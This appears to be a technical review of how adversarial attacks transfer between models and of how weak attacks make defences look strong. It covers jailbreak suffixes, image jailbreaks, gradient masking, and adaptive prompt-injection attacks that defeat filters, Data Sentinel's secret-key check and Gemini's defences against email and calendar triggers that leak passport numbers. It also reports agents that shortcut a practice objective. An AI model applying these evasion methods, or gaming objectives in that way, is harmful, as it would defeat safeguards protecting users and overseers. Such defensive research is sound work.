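For each of four open models, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, then tried all 10,000 suffixes on the other 99 requests. The push strongly predicted which combinations of suffix and request worked. A one-standard-deviation increase multiplied the odds of success by between 3.6 and 35, depending on the model. Movement in other directions also mattered, but less consistently. Similarity of meaning between the old request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in success. This is surprising, since one might expect a suffix for one fraud request to work best on other fraud requests.

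Nearly all of this concerns new requests to the same model. The reasoning may also be circular, because a suffix that stops a model refusing will presumably push its activations away from refusal. The push may therefore partly reflect success rather than cause it. Ball and colleagues addressed this by adding a reward for the push to GCG's objective on Llama 3.2. At the best setting, the success rate across 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1%, a relative gain of about half but a small one in absolute terms. Larger rewards produced worse suffixes than using no reward.

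They tested transfer between models on only one pair. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked fairly well on Qwen 2.5, and the push again predicted which ones. So few suffixes from Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama 3.2 that no feature had a statistically significant effect. Llama 3.2 is the harder of the two to jailbreak, so a suffix strong enough to jailbreak it may be more than strong enough for an easier model. This would fit Angell and colleagues' finding about strength on the source. Transfer can therefore be common in one direction and rare in the other, which no symmetric measure of similarity can explain.

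### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

By 2024, researchers had good reason to expect image jailbreaks to transfer. Adversarial images transferred between classifiers, adversarial suffixes transferred between language models, and several groups had shown that an attacker with access to a vision-language model's parameters could jailbreak it with an image. Schaeffer and colleagues tested more than 40 vision-language models, including 18 they had built.

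They attacked 30 models one at a time. The optimised image always worked on the model it was built for, usually within 500 steps, but had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or language model. They then optimised images against eight models at once, a standard way of improving transfer. These images worked on all eight, about as quickly as on a single model, but still failed on every model outside the group.

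The next tests used easier targets. Four models started from identical parameters and differed only in the extra training data given to three of them. An image built on the model without extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model itself. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data lost most of its effect on that model by the third pass. The score approached its maximum only when the image was built on eight near-copies of the target together, and even that attack failed on one version, which had the same starting parameters but a different order of training.

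Schaeffer and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on the number of possible inputs. A 20-fragment suffix has roughly $10^{100}$ possible values, while one of their images has nearly $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. With so many possible images, the search can find one that exploits only the peculiarities of eight particular models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on ordinary image classifiers also search an enormous number of possible images, and many of them transfer.

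These models have an image encoder, a language model, and a connector, a small network that translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. In the version that resisted the attack, the developers had trained the connector alone before training the rest. It had therefore probably learned a different translation, which may explain why the attack failed.

Gupta and colleagues turned this into a general theory: attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representation cannot unless the two models' representations line up. They begin with a network that computes $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation and $w$ the weights of the last layer. A second network rotates the representation by a matrix $Q^{-1}$ and uses $Q^{T}w$ as its last layer, which undoes the rotation:

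$$(Q^{T}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot\phi(x)$$

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. If an attacker instead adds a change $\delta$ to the representation, the first network's output moves by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. The best $\delta$ for the first network points along $w$, so the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, the effect on the second network is typically a sixty-fourth as large, and half the time it is in the opposite direction.

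Their experiments mostly support this. On the ten ResNet18 copies, changes to the internal representation damaged the network they were built for as much as pixel changes did, but they rarely transferred to the other copies. For language models, they optimised a "soft prompt", a set of 80 vectors fed directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts almost never transferred between independently developed models, whose representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. They transferred across 13 versions of Llama 3 that differed only in fine-tuning, where the average was above 0.9.

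Some of the independent pairs had a CKA as high as 0.99, but CKA ignores rotations, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a rotation is enough to ruin an attack on the representation. CKA is therefore the wrong measure for predicting whether soft prompts transfer, although it might suit attacks made of ordinary text.

To explain the failed image jailbreaks, the theory has to treat a picture as a change to the language model's representation, because it passes through a connector that is different in every model. Two further tests support this. No two models had similar representations of the same pictures just after the connector. And when Gupta and colleagues skipped the encoder and the connector, and optimised the vectors that the language model receives, the attacks transferred. (An attacker who can only upload pictures has no way of doing this.)

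Still, a picture is an input by any ordinary definition, and Gupta and colleagues classed it as a representation after the failures were known. Their theory also shows only that attacks on the input *can* transfer, and the proof assumes two networks that agree on every input, which real models do not. When they optimised text suffixes on two vision-language models and tried them on 14 others, success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that a shared language model helped. The distinction between inputs and representations doesn't predict where in that range a given model will fall, or explain why suffixes optimised on Qwen fail on GPT-5.

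### Methods that carry over

*Claudini* (2026) is about reusing the search method. AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, received a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms, the results of each, and a fixed computing budget. They were told to write a better algorithm, test it, and keep going without human help. The agents wrote programs that search for attack texts rather than writing the texts themselves.

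In the practice task, each program had to find 15 word fragments that would make a model output a given random sequence of ten fragments. The task did not involve harmful requests, and because the sequences were random, a program could not succeed by exploiting their meaning. The main run took 100 rounds and moved from Qwen-2.5-7B to Llama-2-7B and then Gemma-7B as progress on each slowed.

The researchers then ran the best programs on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. For each of 50 ordinary instructions, a program had to find an injection that would make the model output one fixed word instead of doing the task. The best programs by Opus 4.6 and by another model, Kimi K2.6, succeeded on all 50. The best published algorithm succeeded on 41, even after the researchers gave each of the 25 strongest published algorithms 100 rounds of automatic tuning.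 On the 8-billion-parameter version, the success rate was 92% for Kimi's program and 84% for Opus's.

So the programs worked on a new task and a new, defended model. (*Claudini* calls the practice models unrelated to the target, which slightly overstates the difference, since Meta made both Llama 2 and the Llama 3 model underneath SecAlign.) But each attack text only had to work on the model it was optimised for. Each program started afresh on SecAlign and used its gradients throughout. The 100% is therefore no evidence that the resulting texts would work on another model, and the programs can't be used against a model whose parameters are secret. Similarly, Hofer and colleagues' figure of under 2% for suffixes on GPT-5 doesn't show what GCG could do with GPT-5's gradients.

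Attack methods also do not always carry over. A GPT-5.5 agent wrote a program that started its search from a copy of the target, since the ten-fragment target fits within the 15 fragments available. The program had the lowest error of any on new random sequences, but it did worse than the tuned published algorithms on SecAlign because copying the target had solved the practice task without improving the search.

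In a separate experiment, agents developed programs to get harmful requests past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a model that OpenAI built as a filter. They practised on one request, and the researchers tested the programs on 40 others. The best programs from two independent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%, compared with 48% for the best published algorithm. The published algorithm had a lower error on the practice request than either program.

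Late in one of these runs, the agent ran out of real improvements to the method and began each search from the best suffix it had already found. This sharply reduced the error on the practice request but made the new requests no easier to attack.

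## How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

A test of a defence measures how well one attack does, but an operator usually wants to know how well the best attack within the same limits would do. If the tester's attack is weak, the defence looks stronger than it is.

### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues give this difference a name. A model's adversarial risk is its average loss when every input gets the worst change that the rules allow:

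$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in N_\epsilon(x)} \ell\bigl(m_\theta(x'),\,y\bigr)\right]$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is its loss, and $N_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of allowed inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Nobody can calculate the maximum for a large network, because there are far too many inputs to check. A tester instead runs a particular attack $f$, which turns each $x$ into one altered input, and measures

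$$\hat L(\theta, f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\bigl(m_\theta(f(x)),\,y\bigr)\right]$$

The model's obscurity to that attack is $L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta, f)$. It is high when the attack misses many inputs that would fool the model. In tests of classifiers, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate under attack.

No attack can do more damage than the worst allowed change, so $\hat L$ is never greater than $L$. A weak attack therefore always errs in the defence's favour, and running it on more images does not correct this. In ordinary testing, a random sample of images is as likely to make a model look worse as better, and a larger sample reduces the sampling error. Measured risk can be too high only if the sample of images is unlucky or the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing pixels more than the limit allows.

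Obscurity is as hard to calculate as the true risk, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If a model keeps 75% accuracy under one attack and 0% under another with the same limits, its obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 75 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues applied this to five defences, first repeating the kind of test the designers had used and then running a direct attack of their own.

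| Defence | Accuracy in the designers' kind of test | Accuracy under the new attack | Obscurity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| PixelDefend, which makes images more probable before classifying them | 75% | 10% | 65 points |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | 1% | 35 points |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 51% | none found |

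PixelDefend and adversarial training faced changes of up to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, and the others faced up to 2 levels on ImageNet.

### Attacks on part of the system

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) put an image-denoising network in front of a classifier. Denoisers usually learn to match the original image pixel by pixel, but a little noise always remains, and the classifier's layers can amplify it until the label changes. Liao and colleagues instead trained their denoiser to make the classifier's output on the cleaned image match its output on the original.

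The denoiser won a 2017 competition in which the attackers had no access to the defences. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the winning entry averaged 95.3% accuracy. Liao and colleagues also reported tests they called white-box, but they computed those attacks on the classifier without the denoiser. They recognised this distinction, and Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, quote their remark that these "should be called oblivious attacks".

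Uesato and colleagues found that such attacks hardly affected the denoiser, which kept 75% accuracy. A denoiser is a network that turns one image into another, so the denoiser and the classifier together form a single longer network. When Uesato and colleagues followed the gradient of this combined network, accuracy fell to 0%. Athalye and Carlini also reduced it to 0%, using an unmodified standard attack with changes of up to 4 levels, and could make the system give any label they chose.

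The chain rule of calculus shows what the transferred attack had missed. If $t$ is the denoiser and $J$ is the classifier's loss, the gradient of the defended system's loss is

$$\nabla_x J(t(x)) = \left(\frac{\partial t}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla J\,\Big|_{t(x)}$$

The matrix $\partial t/\partial x$ holds the rate at which each output pixel of the denoiser changes with each input pixel. An attack on the classifier alone omits this matrix, so it makes changes that the denoiser has learned to remove. An attack that uses the full gradient tends to make changes that survive the denoiser or that the denoiser turns into something harmful.

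Even a simple filter can look like a strong defence if the attack doesn't account for it. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that blurs an image by averaging each pixel with its neighbours. The blur restored the correct label for 80% of digit images that had been attacked without knowledge of the defence. They then treated the blur as an extra layer of the network and attacked that. On average, this attack didn't have to change the images any more than an attack on the network without the blur.

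The competition's scoring also hid weaknesses, because it averaged each defence's accuracy over all submitted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the winning denoiser's accuracy was as low as 11.8% on some of them. Another entry, which randomly changed each image before classifying it, kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. A real attacker can choose the attack that works best, so a defence's lowest accuracy is a better guide to its risk than its average. The denoiser would not have won if entries had been ranked by their lowest accuracy.

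JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of an attacker's changes. It was one of the weaker image transformations that Guo and colleagues tested as defences in 2017, raising accuracy from 0% to 15% against attacks transferred from the undefended model. They could not attack the defended model directly with the usual gradient method, because JPEG rounds its numbers. The output stays the same under very small changes to the input and then jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

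Uesato and colleagues got round this with an attack that doesn't need a gradient, called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). It picks a random list $v$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, one per pixel, moves the image a short distance $\delta$ along $v$ and then against it, and compares the two losses:

$$g = \frac{J(x+\delta v) - J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

A single estimate is very noisy, but the average of many gives a usable direction. The attack needs only the system's outputs, so it can treat the compression and the classifier as one system. The attack reduced accuracy to 0%.

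Uesato and colleagues included adversarial training as a defence they did not expect to be obscure. Its accuracy was 47% under a gradient attack and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of images withstood the gradient attack but not SPSA. SPSA does not use the model's gradients, so it should have succeeded on many more of these images if the gradients had been misleading. Both methods could still have missed the same weaknesses, so this is not proof of robustness, but it is much better evidence than the denoiser's 75%.

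### Gradients that mislead the search

A direct attack can fail to find inputs that fool the model even when many exist. One cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing those inputs. A developer could easily produce it by making a classifier return only its top label, with no probabilities. The gradient would then be zero almost everywhere, but every adversarial example would still work.

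*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step whose output changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become six ones and four zeros. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence normally to get its output, but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. This gradient is slightly wrong but still useful over many steps. If a filter barely changes ordinary images, as is the case with JPEG compression, the attacker can calculate the gradient as though the filter did nothing.

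Thermometer encoding had 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack and 0% under the new one. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieves by itself. The designers had trained the network against their own weaker attack, so it had never learned to resist a stronger one.

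Stochastic gradients come from defences that behave randomly. Xie and colleagues resized each image and padded its edges at random, so a change that works for one size and position may fail for the next. They tried an attack on 21 fixed patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues simply averaged the gradient over new random patterns at every step, which comes from the identity

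$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[f_r(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x f_r(x)\right]$$

where $r$ stands for the random choices. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the system got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defence repeats a calculation many times. The gradient is a product with one factor for each step, so a hundred factors of 0.9 shrink it to about 0.00003 of its size, and a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply it by nearly 14,000. PixelDefend has this problem because it adjusts an image in many small steps. Its designers considered a direct attack impractical, but Athalye and colleagues used an approximate gradient to reduce the defence's accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues reached with SPSA.

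Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from a single conference, all said to withstand white-box attacks but none mathematically proven to do so. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in 45% of cases. One of the six was a detector that had survived its designers' own adaptive attack, yet it missed even oblivious attacks if they fooled the classifier with high enough confidence. The remaining two of the nine were forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not reduce their reported accuracy.

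### Transferred attacks that beat direct ones

Direct attacks are usually stronger than transferred ones, but gradient masking can reverse this. Tramèr and colleagues studied a version of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, that another group had hardened by training it on single-step gradient attacks, which take much less computation than attacks with many steps. All the attacks below could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 256.

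| Attack on the hardened classifier | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Direct, one gradient step | 26.6% |
| Transferred from the undefended Inception v4, one gradient step | 36.3% |
| Direct, two gradient steps | 58.3% |
| Direct, one random step and then one gradient step | 64.8% |

The direct single-step attack had full access to the model but added less than 5 percentage points to the ordinary error rate, while the transferred attack added 14 without any access to the model.

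Training caused this because a network can reduce its loss on single-step attacks either by becoming hard to fool or by changing its gradient so that a single step no longer finds a good attack. Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of the latter. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss reached by a multi-step attack, but on the hardened network it achieved only 7%. The average cosine between the changes made by the two attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The single-step attack failed because the hardened network's gradients pointed the wrong way. The loss wasn't flat, since those gradients were longer than the ordinary network's.

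The training distorted the loss only in a small region around each image. After a random step out of that region, the gradient is much more useful to the attacker. A random step followed by a gradient step even worked better than two gradient steps, so the first gradient was a worse direction than a random one. A gradient from another network also avoids the distortion, because this training did not change that network's loss.

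The best direct attack was still far stronger than the transferred one, at 64.8% against 36.3%. The exception therefore applies to a badly run direct attack, where the premise that the attacker's search succeeds is false. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker without it can, including building a surrogate. If a transferred attack does better than a direct one under the same limits, the direct search must have missed something, and its result is weak evidence of the defence's strength.

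Thermometer encoding showed this sign before anyone broke it. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their direct attack but only 67% under a transferred one. Athalye and colleagues list other such signs: a single-step attack beats one with many steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, a larger permitted change does not make an attack more successful, or an attack with no limit on the change sometimes fails. A defence can show none of these signs and still have misleading gradients.

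As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks partly on attacks computed on other, fixed networks, since the network in training cannot make those attacks weaker. For a larger network, this reduced the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%. But attacks computed with the network's own parameters remained about as effective as before when they used several steps or a random first step.

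### An adaptive attack with a bad objective

The dropout detector, which Feinman and colleagues proposed, still caught 60% of images under Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack, because the attack's objective was badly scaled. The detector runs the classifier $L$ times, each time with different random parts switched off, and calculates

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\rVert^2$$

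where $F_r(x)$ is the list of label probabilities from run $r$. If every run gives the same answer, $U$ is zero. If half the runs are certain of "cat" and half are certain of "dog", the left-hand term is 1 and the right-hand term is 0.5, so $U$ is 0.5.

The first attack put $U$ into the objective, and the new attack left it out. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ versions of the classifier, each with a fixed set of parts switched off, and added up the ordinary attack loss on each:

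$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

An image that gets the target label from all $K$ versions will probably get it from other versions too. The runs then agree, so $U$ stays low even though the attack never calculates it. Every term uses raw scores instead of probabilities, which avoids the scaling problem. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first attempt, they could truthfully have reported that the detector caught 60% of attacks by someone who knew all its parameters. The figure would have seemed plausible, since the detector caught 75% of oblivious attacks on digits and 95% on CIFAR-10.

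The detector made attacks harder. The average change to a digit rose from 2.05 to 3.68, and the change to a CIFAR-10 photograph became five times as large, although people still could not see it. An image that fools every random version of a network has to be nearly as robust as one that transfers between separately trained networks. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

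### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Designers gradually accepted that they should test against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of new defences with such a test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They defeated all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although almost all thirteen had come with an adaptive test. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of an undefended model. They contacted all the designers, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

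The new attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried and required no new techniques. Some designers had taken an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence and run it on their own defence without considering what needed to change. Others had attacked only part of the system. For seven of the thirteen defences, one lesson was to attack the whole defence, or something close to it, as with the denoiser two years earlier.

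The attacks on five defences used an objective that did not represent success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search can end at an input that doesn't fool the system, so more computation will not help. Badly scaled objectives like the one with $U$ are a separate problem, because the right answer exists but the search has trouble reaching it.

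Some version of the ideas behind the thirteen defences might still help, but the original tests could not have shown that.

### Automated tests in 2025 and 2026

Designing a good attack for each defence takes an expert's time, so researchers have tried to build standard tests. The best known is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to adjust. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's creators ran it on more than 50 defended models in 2020 and in all but one case found lower accuracy than the models' designers had reported, often by more than 10 points. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of hardened image classifiers (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026).

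Running several attacks helps when the search fails for one of them, but not when the objective is wrong for the defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in a defence that gives every label a "dummy" partner. A classifier with $K$ labels then produces $2K$ scores, and training steers attacked images of label $y$ towards its dummy, $y+K$. When a dummy has the highest score, the system returns its real partner, so an image steered to its own label's dummy is still classified correctly.

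AutoAttack tries to make some other score exceed $z_y$, the score of the correct label. Raising the dummy's score achieves that, and is the easiest way to do so, but it leaves the system's answer unchanged. To succeed, an attack has to satisfy

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

Yu and colleagues built an attack that lowers the scores of both the correct label and its dummy label, giving more weight to whichever score is higher. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under the new attack, so the standard test had overstated it by at least 29 percentage points.

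Masked gradients also still mislead testers. Talluri describes a 2025 finding that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. Diffusion purification is a modern relative of the denoiser that uses an image generator to clean up each input. Another 2025 result showed that its robustness collapsed once researchers corrected earlier tests, which had calculated its gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes. Talluri's own tool screens models for masking before running expensive attacks, and 92% of the cases it flagged were genuine. That figure doesn't count masked models that the tool missed.

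Even standard attacks perform differently depending on the software that implements them. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) point to unverified code, mismatched models and unequal computing budgets as sources of unreliable results. Their benchmark runs different implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result.

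A more ambitious approach is to have a language model study each defence and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collected 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. An agent received the code and succeeded if it cut a defence's accuracy to less than half. In March 2025, the agent that did best on the published defences beat 21% of them. In the July conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents working together beat 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

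In the March results, the best agent got only 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. Its single-step attack worked on 13, and its multi-step attack on 11. In one case, where a step had no gradient, the agent invented one that just added up the pixels. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix. An agent's failure to break a defence is therefore no more evidence of robustness than any other weak attack's failure, and the agents' 37% is only a lower bound on the share of those defences that an expert could break.

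Those agents used models from 2025, and current models would probably do much better. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defences. But an agent can use more than one strategy, and the agents in *Claudini* have since designed attack algorithms that beat the best published ones against defended language models.

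## Language-model defences under fixed and adaptive attack

Designers of language-model defences often test them on a published list of jailbreaks or injections, each of which worked on some earlier model when the attack first appeared. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences, each with a version of the four-step attack loop. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded in more than 90% of cases against most of the twelve.

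### Twelve defences in four families

Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks material from outside sources and tells the model not to trust it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that material. RPO uses gradient search to write a protective prompt.

Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection. Filters read the text going into or coming out of a model and block whatever they flag. Three of the four filters are small language models that their developers fine-tuned on known attacks and harmless prompts, and Google hasn't published how the fourth, Model Armor, works. The last family relies on a check whose details the attacker is not supposed to know. It includes MELON, with its masked second run, and Data Sentinel.

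For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work.

| Family | Defence | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Search | 95% or more |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Prompting | RPO | Gradient | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
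| Training | MetaSecAlign | Search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more |
| Filter | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Hidden check | MELON | Search | 95% |

The evaluations mostly tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used, so readers cannot use the attack success rates to rank the defences. The evaluations also left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. An injection in that text cannot change the plan, but this design suits only some tasks.

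Fixed attacks had succeeded much less often. The injections supplied with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on it, and MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% success rate against their defence.

After each attempt to get past a filter, the attacker's search received the filter's confidence score as well as its decision, so it could tell which failed attempts had come close. Many of the injections that got through read like ordinary office notes in which a policy or reminder required the action the attacker wanted. A filter that sees only the note has little evidence of an attack, and a stricter threshold would block real notes too. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, adding either Protect AI or PIGuard already cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. PIGuard's 71% was the best result of any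 filter, but it came with this loss of completed tasks.

The attack on Data Sentinel is the closest parallel to Carlini and Wagner's joint objectives. Data Sentinel gives a second model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key and ignore the incoming text. If the second model fails, the text has presumably hijacked it, and the system rejects the text. An attacker therefore needs text that redirects the main model but leaves the second one able to repeat the key. The attacking model's reward had a term for each condition, with a weight of 1.5 on the key term. Its early attempts all scored badly, but it then found a few that partly worked, and its score jumped as it refined them. The finished attack made a model that was supposed to classify sentiment detect spam instead, with over 80% accuracy, about what an undefended model achieved.

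### The same search with no defence

Unlike AgentDojo's fixed template, the search could make up to 800 attempts per case, used a better method of finding attacks, and gained information about the system it was attacking. Any of these differences could raise the success rate.

Nasr and colleagues also ran both attacks on undefended models, which shows how much the search improves on the other attack when there is no defence to adapt to. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median includes only the cases in which the search succeeded.

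| Defence | Fixed template | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The search raised the success rate by 70 points with no defence and by 71 points with Spotlighting. Most of the rise from 28% to 99% with Spotlighting therefore came from using a stronger attack rather than from adapting to the defence. Spotlighting's main weakness is that it barely affected either attack. The 1% figure came from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which alone had reduced the fixed template's success rate to 5%.

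PIGuard shows the more usual pattern of weaker protection against adaptive attacks than fixed ones. It stopped every fixed attack that would otherwise have worked, but only 29% of the attacks that the adaptive search would otherwise have found.

MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B, so the two models can be compared fairly. The fixed template succeeded in 35% of cases on the original model and 5% on the fine-tuned one. The search succeeded in 100% of cases on the original and 96% on the fine-tuned model, though fine-tuning raised its median number of queries from 14 to 37.

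A fixed attack can reveal little about a model's security, as the results for GPT-5 Mini show. The template never succeeded against this model, with or without an external defence, so a test using only that template would have made even the undefended model look secure. The search succeeded in 75% of cases on the undefended model and in 47% to 81% with a defence added. It succeeded least often against Spotlighting, which may have helped, though the search's results vary a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

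### A crowd against a program

The human attacks came from the contest with more than 500 participants. Each challenge paired a user task with an attacker task, and the organisers ran the same pair with and without each defence. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

The share of submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of these defences. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions worked without Spotlighting and 43.7% worked with it. The share also rose with PromptGuard, from 9.3% to 23.8%. The scoring is a likelier cause of these increases than the defences themselves. Shorter injections earned more points, so contestants who had found one that worked had good reason to keep submitting trimmed versions of it. They could also reuse what they had learned on one challenge in the matching challenge.

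Both the contestants and the search attempted 29 challenges, each a combination of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every challenge, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison treats the whole crowd as a single attacker, with up to several hundred independent attempts at each challenge, while the search had one run. Several runs of the search would probably have narrowed the gap. Only three people tried all 29 challenges. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The evidence that people are better than the search at breaking these defences is therefore fairly weak, but someone in the crowd would still have broken a defence that had passed the automated test.

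### Eight defences for Gemini, attacked twice

Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compared oblivious and adaptive attacks more directly, by running the same algorithms with and without the defence in place. Their paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, studies an assistant that can read a user's email or calendar. An attacker sends the user a message or calendar invitation containing planted text, which they call a trigger. When the user asks for a summary, the trigger is meant to make Gemini send the attacker a private detail from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

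The attacker doesn't know the passport number or the conversation, so the trigger has to work on conversations it has never met. Shi and colleagues wrote 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario and set some aside for testing. If $u_i$ is a conversation, $d_i$ the private detail in it and $t$ the trigger, the attacks try to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\bigl(M(u_i, d_i, t)\bigr)$$

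where $M$ is the model's output, and $S$ is 1 if that output contains a correct call to the right tool with the right detail and 0 otherwise. Each step used a fresh random batch of 25 to 50 training conversations, which kept the trigger from depending on the peculiarities of a few. The published rates are for the best trigger from each attack on the test conversations. Choosing the winner on the test set flatters the attack slightly, but with 500 conversations and fewer than 20 triggers to choose from, the effect should be small.

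Shi and colleagues used three algorithms. Actor-Critic has one model write triggers and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini assigns to the tool call the attacker wants. Beam Search starts from a plain request, adds random word fragments and keeps those that raise this probability. TAP, which Hofer and colleagues later used against GPT-5, uses only Gemini's output. The grades that normally guide TAP didn't work well because a tool call either leaks the number or doesn't, so they instead measured how many edits would turn the actual output into the desired one. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defence, in every scenario at least one algorithm succeeded on more than 70% of test conversations, and a very effective trigger cost less than $10 to make.

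They then tested eight defences in one scenario, in which an attacker steals a passport number through a calendar invitation. They optimised triggers first on the undefended model and then on the defended one. The table gives the highest success rate achieved by any of the three algorithms.

| Defence | Oblivious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which flags improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
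| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Self-reflection, in which the model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Classifier that reads the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

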